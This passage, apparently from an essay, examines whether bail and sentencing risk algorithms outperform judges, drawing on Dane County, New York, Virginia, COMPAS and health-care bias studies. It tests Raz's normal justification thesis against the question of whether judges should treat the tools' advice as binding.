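Researchers usually grade such tools by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who returned, with ties counting as half. Suppose two defendants who missed court scored 5 and 3, and two who returned scored 4 and 1. The tool ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly and gets one wrong (the 3 against the 4), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

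Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. These tools predict risk better than chance, but when comparing a defendant who goes on to have the predicted outcome with one who doesn't, they rank the wrong one as riskier roughly a third of the time.

The New York algorithm had an AUC of 0.707, which is within that range. The figures come from different groups of defendants, so they are only roughly comparable, but the predictions of the algorithm that seemed to cut crime by a quarter were clearly not exceptionally accurate. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, an AUC can't show whether a tool will improve decisions, because that depends on the judge. Even an excellent tool could add nothing if a judge already ranked defendants perfectly, while a poor one would help a judge who released people at random.

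### The trial in Dane County

The most direct test of a risk tool in court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the county's first hearings, in which the judge saw the output of the widely used Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of new crime, and to flag a risk of violence. A second formula turns these results into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go home, or a "signature bond", which costs him nothing.

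Random assignment gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Because they were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. We can compare the halves without knowing that number. If judges with the tool give signature bonds to 560 people who then stay out of trouble, and judges without it do so for 550, then the judges with the tool demanded needless bail from about ten fewer people.

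*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first-arrest cases. Seeing the algorithm's advice didn't significantly change how often judges made mistakes, in either direction. This held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

The tool never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate the highest and lowest possible error rates when comparing the tool alone with the judge. Even so, using the tool alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail. There was generally no significant difference in how often someone would be released and go on to offend.

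The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which says without qualification that replacing the judge gives worse performance. When the outcome is any new crime and both kinds of mistake count equally, the tool's total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but the range of possible values for all defendants was too wide to show whether it was higher overall. For new violent crime, the tool's total error rate was clearly higher overall, according to an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

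Both versions use interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results, which are similar. The tool's advice changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the tool's output, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But about the same share of cases led to a new crime with the tool (28%) as without it (27%). The tool also had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

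Danser and colleagues offer two explanations but aren't certain of either. The tool may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave badly on a signature bond but well on cash bail. If that's right, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime, though it could still have spared people unnecessary bail.

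Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judges and would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often. But Llama 3 is several generations behind the models of 2026, and it saw only a checklist of facts and one set of instructions. The result is a reason to test a chatbot before letting it decide bail, but it provides very little evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

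### How far judges follow the advice

In Dane County, judges who had not seen the algorithm's recommendation decided differently from it in 30.1% of cases, compared with 24.5% for judges who had. Seeing the recommendation therefore brought only about one decision in 18 into line with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% agreement among judges who saw the recommendation, but the figure is about 75% based on the trial's own counts.

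New York's judges have gone against their current tool more often than Dane County's judges did. They were harsher than the tool when they disagreed with it, whereas Dane County's judges were usually more lenient. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 first hearings from 2021 to 2023, in which the tool recommended release without bail in 88% of all cases and nearly 80% of felony cases. Judges followed those recommendations only about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025).

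The bail judge from the first section, who seldom departs from the recommendation on her screen, is therefore not typical of judges in the courts researchers have studied most closely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence in this research that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and one study of sentencing in Virginia found that the tool's influence faded over time. They also note that good studies cover only a few tools and places, nearly all in the United States. Other courts, hospitals or lenders may put more pressure on people to follow the tools.

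If a tool is better than most judges but they often overrule it, offering it only as advice wastes much of its value. Anyone who accepts the findings of Angelova and colleagues therefore has a reason to want the advice to bind. The Dane County results give no such reason, so it matters why the studies disagree.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Tool | Decision | Outcome to avoid | Tool alone compared with judges |
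|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Machine-learning model built for the study | Release or jail | Missed court date | Better, in a simulation |
| Angelova and colleagues | Risk score in long use | Release or detain | Missed court date or new arrest | Better than 90% of judges |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Public Safety Assessment | Signature bond or cash bail | Mainly new crime | More needless bail |

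The most obvious difference is the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted theirs to hundreds of thousands of New York cases and tested it on others from the same city. The Public Safety Assessment is a short national checklist, and it worked poorly in Dane County. But sophistication explains only part of the New York result. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, also beat the judges there, and the machine-learning model's gains were only 25% larger than the regression's.

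Judges differ from place to place, as defendants do. A tool can improve decisions more where judges are inconsistent, and we can't infer from the trial in one Wisconsin county how good the judges are in New York. Even within the mid-Atlantic city, the same tool was better than one judge and worse than another, so a claim that algorithms beat judges needs to specify which judges.

The decisions also differ between New York and Dane County. A jailed defendant can't miss court, so in New York, better choices about whom to jail directly reduce missed hearings. A better forecast has less chance to make a difference in Dane County, where some defendants pay their cash bail and go home, and others stay in jail despite a signature bond because immigration officials or another court want them held. New crimes are also harder to measure than missed hearings, since the record depends on whom the police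 catch.

The studies also differ in whether they held the release rate fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues did so in their main comparisons, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranks people better than judges do. The Dane County researchers evaluated the tool's recommendations with its existing cut-off. In the hearings without the tool, the judges demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases, while the tool would have recommended it in about 36%. A tool that recommends bail that much more often will probably recommend more needless bail, even if it ranks people as well as the judges do. With a higher cut-off, the tool might have scored much better on this measure, although Danser and colleagues found that it sorted people poorly, which suggests that its ranking was weak too.

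As with the chest-pain patients, where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a tool's decisions lead to needless bail for 30 people and the release of 10 who go on to offend, while a judge's figures are 20 and 15. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge does better, with 35 mistakes to the tool's 40. If releasing an offender is three times as bad as needless bail, the same decisions give the tool a weighted total of 60 (30 + 3 × 10) and the judge 65 (20 + 3 × 15), so the tool does better.

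Ben-Michael and colleagues ran this calculation on the real cases, using a very wide range of weights. For new crime of any kind, the judge is clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. Below that threshold, the results are inconclusive, and the tool is not clearly better at any weight they tried. For violent crime, the threshold in their earlier version is only 0.35, so the judge is better even if a violent offence is considered up to about 2.8 times as bad as needless bail.

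In Dane County, the formula that turned scores into recommendations reflected local policies, values and resources. A judge who followed a recommendation would therefore have accepted the county's view of how much risk to tolerate, as well as the tool's forecast.

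## Is outperforming the judge enough to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis?

The bail studies suggest that an algorithm can outperform some judges in some courts. Take one of those judges. The argument that the tool's recommendations ought to bind her has four premises:

1. The tool predicts better than the judge which defendants will miss court or commit a crime.
2. She would therefore decide more cases as her reasons require if she followed its recommendations than if she decided alone.
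3. If a person would act better on her own reasons by treating certain directives as binding than by judging directly, those directives have authority over her.
4. A directive with authority replaces her own assessment of the matter and isn't just added to it.

The conclusion is that she ought to do what the tool recommends, even when she disagrees.

Researchers can test the first premise, though only for particular judges. The second doesn't follow from the first alone, since the tool may have a badly placed cut-off or leave out things the judge ought to consider. Suppose for now that the tool has neither fault, and that its recommendations are right by the judge's own standards more often than her decisions are.

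The third premise is Raz's normal justification thesis, which applies only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Many philosophers reject the thesis, but even someone who accepts it should hesitate to conclude that an algorithm's output is binding just because judges would decide better by following it than by judging alone.

### Following, ignoring or weighing the advice

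A judge can follow all of the tool's recommendations, ignore them, or weigh them as evidence in making her own decision, as she would a probation officer's opinion.

Raz's thesis compares only two options, following a directive and ignoring it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, quotes his 1986 wording, in which the alternative to accepting directives as binding is "trying to follow the reasons which apply to him directly". The law normally expects a judge to weigh an advisory algorithm's output. So the tool could pass Raz's test even if weighing its advice would be better than either following or ignoring it.

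Raz's answer was that people who weigh an authority's directives against their own view of the case lose the benefit of that authority. He insists, in a passage Himma quotes in *Just Cause You're Smarter than Me*, that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others".

Part of the case for this is that a judge who weighs the tool's score together with the file can count the same fact twice. Suppose 15% of all defendants miss court, and the tool puts one man's risk at 40% because he has missed three hearings. The judge reads the score, finds the three missed hearings in his file, and raises her estimate to 60% because of them. But the tool had already raised his risk from 15% to 40% for those same hearings, so she has counted them a second time.

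The other part is that weighing gives up some of the gain in accuracy. If a judge weighs the recommendation along with her own opinion, her opinion will sometimes prevail, and she will then replace the more reliable judgment with the less reliable one. Giving the tool more weight makes this happen less often, so by this reasoning she should keep adding weight until her own opinion never prevails.

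Both arguments are good, but they apply only to what the tool has already taken into account. Suppose the judge remembers that a snowstorm closed the roads on the day of one of the three missed hearings. The tool has no record of the weather. If she lowers her estimate because of the storm, she isn't counting anything twice, and her judgment on this point may be better than the tool's.

### A thousand cases

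Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, and in each one her reasons require either release or detention. She would make 200 mistakes if she followed the tool every time and 250 if she ignored it, so the tool passes Raz's test.

Now suppose she reads the recommendations and overrides 100 of them. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects a mistake or turns a right decision into a wrong one. If the tool was wrong in 40 of the 100, she corrects 40 mistakes and makes 60 new ones, so the total number of mistakes rises to 200 − 40 + 60 = 220. If the tool was wrong in 65, the total falls to 200 − 65 + 35 = 170.

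If a judge overrides the tool *n* times and the tool was wrong in *w* of those cases, the number of mistakes changes by *n* − 2*w*. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if the tool is wrong in more than half of those cases.

A judge who makes 250 mistakes alone can improve on a tool that makes 200 because she doesn't have to act on every disagreement. Suppose that, deciding alone, she would disagree with the tool in 300 of the 1,000 cases, and that the tool would be right in 175 of them and she in 125, which accounts for her 50 extra mistakes. Whether she improves on the tool depends on which of the 300 disagreements she acts on once she can see its recommendation.

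| What the judge does | Overrides | Tool wrong in these | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Acts on every disagreement | 300 | 125 | 250 |
| Acts on 100, chosen badly | 100 | 40 | 220 |
| Acts on 100, chosen well | 100 | 65 | 170 |

If the judge picked 100 of her 300 disagreements with the tool at random, the tool would be wrong in about 42 of them. So a judge who finds only 40 of the tool's errors in 100 picks can't tell her good disagreements from her bad ones, and Raz's argument applies fully to her. With random picks, overriding the tool 100 times would lead to about 217 mistakes, 200 times to about 233, and all 300 times to 250, so she would make the fewest mistakes by never overriding it.

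A judge who finds 65 is just as inaccurate when she decides alone, but she has some idea of when to trust herself. She makes 30 fewer mistakes by weighing the tool's advice than by following it. On Raz's theory, authority is meant to help people act on their reasons, but binding her to the tool would make her act on them less well. A less accurate judge can therefore have good reason not to treat a more accurate tool as binding.

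This is also why a study that only compares the tool's accuracy with the judge's can't settle whether she should defer. Researchers need to examine what happens when she sees the advice and departs from it, as Angelova and colleagues did in their study of overrides.

The threshold is no longer one half if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly releasing someone is three times as bad as wrongly jailing someone. If the judge releases a defendant the tool would detain, a bad override does three times as much harm as a good one prevents, so she needs to be right more than three times in four. If she jails a defendant the tool would release, a good override prevents the worse mistake, so being right more than once in four is enough. Someone who thinks needless jailing is the worse mistake would set a stricter standard for the overrides that put people in jail.

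### Which judges, and in which cases

A defender of Raz can accept all of this by limiting the tool's authority to cases where the judge has no good ground for disagreeing. Such limits are part of Raz's theory because, as Quigley (2023) explains in *Against Deference to Authority*, he thinks authority is piecemeal, varying with the person and the subject matter. Raz's example is a pharmacologist who knows more about drugs than the people who write drug regulations. When deciding whether to take an illegal drug for a rare condition, she should consult her own knowledge, but on matters outside pharmacology she should defer to the law like anyone else.

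Some judges, like the one in ten who outperformed the tool in Angelova and colleagues' study, would be exempt from following it in any case. Others may be exempt only in some types of case. A judge who has spent years dealing with addiction might choose well when to override the tool for defendants who use drugs, but badly for defendants accused of fraud. A rule that made every judge follow the tool in every case would give it more authority than Raz's thesis supports.

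A court might still want a uniform rule so that a man's freedom doesn't depend on which judge is on duty. Cyr mentions that authority can help people act on their reasons by solving coordination problems and by saving them the time and energy of full deliberation. Skilled judges also benefit from both. But saving time is a reason to follow the tool in routine cases and think harder about unusual ones, not to follow it always. Quigley argues that coordination can't establish authority without some advantage in judgment, because a tyranny can also coordinate people by threatening them. Likewise, a bad tool would make judges as consistent as a good one. Consistency has some value, but in the example above the skilled judge would make 30 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases to achieve it.

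Quigley also raises the harder problem that nobody can list in advance all the cases in which a person knows better. Suppose a government restricts travel between districts during a pandemic, and both the restrictions and the slow process for getting an exemption are reasonable. A woman's relative is ill and suffering a few streets away, just across a district boundary. She is no expert on pandemics, but she can see that the boundary wasn't drawn with her relative in mind. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise".

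The judge who remembers the snowstorm has the same problem. She may be bad at estimating risk in general but right about this hearing. To find out whether the tool binds her here, she has to consider how reliable her memory is and how much the storm matters, which is the kind of deliberation about the merits that a binding directive was supposed to replace. Quigley concludes that three parts of Raz's theory don't fit together: that authority is piecemeal, that it excludes competing reasons, and that people can use it when deciding what to do.

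Quigley would replace the exclusion with a habit of obedience. A person with this habit normally complies without deliberating, but certain warning signs prompt her to stop and think. She accepts some mistakes in return for speed and protection against her own biases. A bail judge could work like this, and, as with overrides, the warning signs would help if they mostly occurred where the tool is wrong. In Angelova and colleagues' study, one thing that misled the weaker judges was an out-of-state address, which looks like a warning sign but predicts very little. Judges who followed the tool by habit would therefore need training in which apparent warning signs to ignore.

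### Clear mistakes and limits of jurisdiction

Raz held that a legitimate authority's directives generally bind even when they are mistaken, but in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. For example, if someone adds about thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, though it may be off by very little. A total that is off by thousands may look right until someone redoes the sum.

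An exception for clear mistakes wouldn't defeat the purpose of authority, because people can spot such mistakes without redoing the authority's work. Raz left open whether legitimate authority has this limit. In a bail case, a clear mistake might be a record of a missed hearing on a day when the defendant was in the county's own jail. A recommendation to detain a harmless man could be a much greater mistake, but the judge might discover it only by assessing his risk herself, and by assumption she is worse at that than the tool.

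The snowstorm falls between these cases. The judge can be sure about the storm without repeating the tool's work, but she can't tell from that how much the man's risk should drop. If the software allows it, she could remove the missed hearing from his record and run the tool again. She would be correcting a fact, which she is in a good position to do, and letting the formula combine the facts. This fits Meehl's distinction between gathering facts and combining them, and it lets her use what she knows without relying on her own estimate of the risk.

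*De facto* binding force has no such exceptions. A judge who accepts every recommendation because she is short of time will also accept those based on obvious errors in the file.

Legitimate authority is also limited in subject matter. As Placani summarizes Raz's view, a directive can exclude even very weighty reasons within its jurisdiction, but not even trivial ones outside it. If the tool has authority only over the risk that a defendant will miss court, its advice gives the judge no reason to disregard the fact that the defendant's mother depends on him for care.

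This limit is a serious problem for the four-premise version of the argument. Such a tool replaces only the judge's estimate of the risk. She still has to decide whether that risk justifies jail, so the recommendation to detain doesn't bind her. For it to bind, the tool (or the court that set its cut-off) would have to be better than she is at balancing risk against everything else that matters in the case, and evidence that the tool forecasts better doesn't establish that.

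### A judge who doesn't know how good she is

Even if the recommendation falls within the tool's jurisdiction, whether it binds a particular judge depends on whether her overrides help, and she may not know if they do. Because of the selective labels problem, she sees what happens only after overrides that lead to release. She might have 20 such outcomes, 12 of them good. If her overrides were right half the time, she would still do at least that well about a quarter of the time by luck.

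A judge deciding whether to override the algorithm can start from what is known about judges in general. Suppose one judge in ten is skilled, as in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, and that, using the earlier invented figures, a skilled judge who overrides makes 170 mistakes and an unskilled one makes 220. A judge who knows nothing else about herself should then expect 0.1 × 170 + 0.9 × 220 = 215 mistakes if she overrides and 200 if she follows the algorithm. She would need more than a 40% chance of being skilled to expect fewer mistakes from overriding. Nearly every judge may feel that her chance is at least that high, which is a reason to rely on records instead.

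On the same figures, a court that could identify its skilled judges and exempt only them would average 197 mistakes, three fewer than if it made everyone follow the tool. The case for exemptions is therefore weak if good judges are rare and only moderately better than the tool. It gets stronger as good judges become more common or their advantage over the tool grows.

But this shows only what a sensible judge would do when she is uncertain, not whether the tool has authority over her. Raz's thesis requires that a person be "likely" to do better by accepting the directives, which could mean likely given the facts about her or given what she can find out. A skilled judge who doesn't know she is skilled would do better to override the tool, so on the first reading it has no authority over those decisions. On the second reading it does, until someone shows her the records. The second reading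 would therefore let a court extend the tool's authority by keeping its judges ignorant of how well they do, which would be strange.

*The Service Conception*, in which Raz later revised the theory, adds the condition that an authority exists only if its subjects can know that it meets the conditions for legitimacy. Raz argued that if they can't form reliable beliefs about this, they will follow the right authority only haphazardly. He thinks a thing is knowable if an inquiry suited to its importance would reveal it, and he allows people to rely partly on the testimony of others. So a bail judge wouldn't have to run a study herself, but somebody would. Because the decision is whether people go to jail, the vendor's marketing material wouldn't be enough. A trial from a distant county wouldn't be enough either, since the results vary so much from place to place. A court that has never checked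 how its tool compares with its own judges can't claim that the tool has authority over them in Raz's sense.

*The Service Conception* also raises the question of whether a subject must *actually* believe that the authority is legitimate, and finds that Raz's writings point in opposite directions. In some places he stresses self-reliance, arguing that people who obey a legitimate authority still act on their own judgment, because that judgment led them to recognize the authority. That seems to require belief. Doing the right thing doesn't require it, since people can also do that out of fear of punishment. A judge who follows a good tool because it is the default, or because she fears blame, does what her reasons require. But she does so only because the court happened to buy a good tool, and her own judgment played no part.

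Elsewhere Raz defends governments that act on a true view of what is good for people, even if many citizens reject that view. Nazis and religious extremists, he remarks, are part of the reason we need governments at all. They are unlikely to believe that a decent government has authority over them, so belief can't be a requirement. *The Service Conception* objects to reconciling the two positions by requiring only that people *could* come to know that the authority is legitimate. Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian theory were true, and the egalitarian philosopher John Rawls studied it at length and remained unconvinced. It is hard to see what it would mean to say that Rawls could "in principle" have known it was true. The paper concludes that Raz must choose between self-reliance and his view of government.

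If a bail judge must believe that the tool outperforms her before it has authority over her, she can escape that authority by being too vain to accept that a checklist does better. If her belief isn't required, the tool may bind her without her knowing it, and we can no longer say that she exercises her own judgment by following it. But the problem is less severe here than in politics, where no experiment could have settled Rawls and Nozick's disagreement about justice. How often a judge errs when she overrides the tool is a matter of fact, at least once everyone agrees how to count mistakes, and a court could collect the evidence and show it to her. It seems reasonable to require that such evidence exist and that judges have access to it, without requiring that the most stubborn of them be persuaded.

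Placani doubts that even good evidence of this sort would be enough. She relies on a distinction, which Raz accepts, between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. Someone who believes a ladder is sound might still accept that it is unsafe until she has checked it. In Placani's view, the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it *is* legitimate, which the knowability condition requires. If she is right, a study showing that judges do better by deferring would support a policy of deference, but it wouldn't show that the tool has any right to their obedience.

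Raz could reply that there is nothing further to believe, because on his theory having legitimate authority just *is* issuing directives that people have sufficient reason to treat as binding. Placani's objection works only if legitimacy involves something more, and whether it does is part of the wider dispute about his theory. Her distinction is still useful for thinking about software. A court that wants more accurate decisions needs its judges only to act as if the software's advice were binding, and it can drop that policy when a better tool or better judges become available.

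She also argues that false beliefs can explain or excuse actions but can't justify them. If a skilled judge defers to the algorithm because she wrongly thinks she is unskilled, her mistake explains why she defers and perhaps excuses her. But it doesn't justify deferring in the cases where she would have done better. The same is true of an unskilled judge who overrides the algorithm because she thinks she is skilled.

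Placani also worries that the idea of acting better on one's reasons may be too vague. In Dane County, for example, how the tool compared with judges depended on how bad needless bail is relative to releasing someone who offends. If a judge's reasons don't determine how much worse one error is than the other, or do so only roughly, there may be no answer to whether she would do better by deferring to the tool, and more data about defendants wouldn't provide one.

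### The defendant's own reasons

A judge's office limits the reasons she may act on. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* illustrates this with a sports commissioner whose favourite team is the Brewers. He can favour them as a fan, but his role gives him a reason not to act on that favouritism at work. The judge likewise shouldn't act on her fear of a bad headline. Once we set such reasons aside, a tool that helps her protect the public and jail fewer people needlessly does help her act on the reasons she ought to act on.

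The defendant holds no office. He has reasons to keep his job, pay his rent, look after his children and prepare his defence. He also has reasons to come back to court and not to hurt anyone. Applying Raz's test to him means asking whether he would follow *these* reasons better by treating a decision to detain him as binding than by deciding for himself what to do.

Often, a defendant would not comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the tool's decision than by following his own judgment. Suppose that 120 of the tool's 200 mistakes consist of jailing people who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. For each of them, going home would have served almost every reason he had, including his duty to return. The tool may have jailed fewer such people than the judge would have, but to establish its authority over the defendant, we would need to compare the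 tool with the defendant, and the bail studies don't do that. A defendant may overestimate his own reliability, but he also knows things about his plans that are unavailable to the court and the software.

The case of the man who would have missed court isn't straightforward either. On Raz's account, authority works through the subject's own actions. It gives him a directive, and he does better by complying. Jail mostly takes the decision away from him. An order to phone the court every Monday would be more like Raz's model, because a forgetful man has reason to attend his hearing and would do better by following the order than by relying on his memory. A tool that was good at identifying who needed such an order might help to give the court authority over him in a way that a recommendation to detain him could not.

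One reply is that the defendant shares some of the judge's reasons. Everyone has reason to support just institutions, and a court that protects people while jailing as few as possible is such an institution. Raz would be sympathetic to part of this. As *The Service Conception* explains, he thinks reasons for action come from what is valuable, and that a person can have a reason without recognizing it. The defendant therefore can't dismiss other people's safety as only the judge's concern. If the tool makes the court better at its work, he has some reason to support its use. Before his arrest, he might have voted for it, since it reduced his chance of being jailed needlessly.

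But the defendant can have a reason to support the tool's use without having a reason to treat its output as binding on him. Because authority is piecemeal, the reply has to show that he in particular would act better on all of his reasons taken together, and a benefit spread across the county doesn't show that. The reply also assumes that the court is just, but the defendant may be objecting that a court treats him unjustly when it lets software settle whether he goes to jail. Quigley similarly argues that democratic legitimacy can't be an independent ground for the state's authority because it presupposes that authority.

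Even where the reply succeeds, it gives the defendant a reason to respect the court's order whether the judge followed the tool or never consulted it. That reason comes from the justice of the court, so the tool's accuracy matters only insofar as it makes the court more just. A judge's duty to defer to the tool doesn't become the defendant's duty.

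## Does the algorithm track the reasons that count, and who bears its errors?

In the example of the thousand cases, we counted the tool's mistakes by the judge's own standards. Researchers can rarely do that, so they compare a tool's output with whatever outcome the records contain, which may be only loosely related to what the judge ought to care about. Raz's dependence thesis requires an authority's directives to rest on reasons that already apply to the people it directs, and a tool can predict the recorded outcome very well without meeting that requirement.

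### What the target leaves out

An *omitted payoff* is a consideration that should bear on a decision but isn't part of what the algorithm predicts. Suppose a jail has one bed left and a judge has two defendants. One has a 30% risk of missing court and is the only carer for two small children. The other has a 25% risk, and nobody depends on him. A tool that ranks people by risk would recommend detaining the carer. If the law lets the judge consider the children, she might reasonably detain the other defendant, but her choice would count as a mistake in a study that measured only missed hearings.

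The problem is smaller where the law limits the reasons an official may consider, as New York's bail law did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges ordinarily consider retribution and deterrence in sentencing, as well as the risk of a new offence, so the problem is larger there.

A *proxy target* is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Courts care about crime, but they record arrests and convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported, and that the gap between recorded and real crime can vary with police resources. Suppose 40 of every 100 released defendants commit a crime in each of two districts. Police arrest half of the offenders in the heavily patrolled district and a quarter in the other, so the recorded rates are 20% and 10%. A tool trained on those records would rate people from the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky.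 It would also pass its tests, because researchers would check it against the same kind of record.

Lenders use profit as a proxy for creditworthiness. The car-loan software's higher profits came partly from higher interest rates, and a borrower who would repay at either rate is more profitable at the higher one but no more creditworthy.

Almost every measurement stands in for something else, so using a proxy doesn't necessarily violate the dependence thesis. We need to know where the proxy fails to track the real reason, and for whom.

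### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case is an American health care tool that helped choose patients for extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The tool predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasoning that sicker people need more treatment. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool tended to give Black patients lower scores.

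Among patients whom the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Yet *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy at predicting cost would not have revealed this disparity.

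According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so in a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would have gone to different people.

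The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

Suppose that the original algorithm, despite its bias, found sicker patients on average than doctors did on their own. The study doesn't show this, but it is possible. Doctors would then act better on their reasons by following the algorithm than by ignoring it, as the normal justification thesis requires, even though many of its scores reflected how little the health system had spent on a patient. Raz allows authority to be piecemeal, so one could defend the theory by limiting the algorithm's authority to patients whose cost tracks their need. But it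 would then bind doctors mostly when they treated white patients, and nobody would design a hospital that way. It makes more sense to have the algorithm predict need instead of cost.

### Young offenders in Virginia

Some omitted payoffs are harder to correct for because the same fact counts both for and against a harsher sentence. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, imagines a judge sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends talked her into stealing a car. Her youth makes her more likely to offend again but also less to blame, and a risk score includes only the first effect.

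Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a lenient recommendation. Those who qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges were paying attention to the tool. Yet fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one, and judges were systematically lenient with young defendants who had high scores.

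Introducing the tool still hurt young defendants. Their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew 12% longer. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%, so judges' discretion protected young defendants from most of the increase that full compliance would have caused.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. In the published version of the paper (2024), they conclude that strict adherence to its recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened the sentences of the young.

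They also suggest that earlier research, including the New York bail study, may have overestimated how often judges predict badly, since a judge who knowingly spares a risky teenager hasn't made a prediction error. How far this applies to bail is uncertain. A defendant awaiting trial hasn't been convicted of anything, so reduced blame is not obviously a proper reason for releasing him. But jail may do more lasting harm to a teenager than to an older man, and that would be a proper reason. The data don't show which reason a judge acted on.

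### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Even a tool with the right target will make errors, and they may fall more heavily on one group than another. The most famous dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk.

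Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because about the same proportion of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. Statisticians call this *predictive parity*.

Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a tool with predictive parity can't also have equal error rates if one group reoffends more often than the other. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

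The conflict is easier to see in an invented example with a wider gap. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
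| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. It is four times as high in group A as in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

Chouldechova's formula gives the general relation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1. The second and third factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from *p*.

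A court could equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it cut group A's rate to 10% while keeping flags 60% reliable, it could flag only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders, or 15%. A better tool for group A might still catch 300 reoffenders while flagging only 50 harmless people. But then 86% of those flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so the court would be jailing members of group B on weaker evidence. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags a harmless person.

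A judge has good reason to want predictive parity, because without it the same flag would indicate different risks in different groups. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about false positives. Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a flag adds 30 days in jail, and 40% of harmless people in group A are flagged but only 10% in group B. Harmless people then serve an average of 12 extra days in group A and 3 in group B. The 9-day gap equals the 30 days multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

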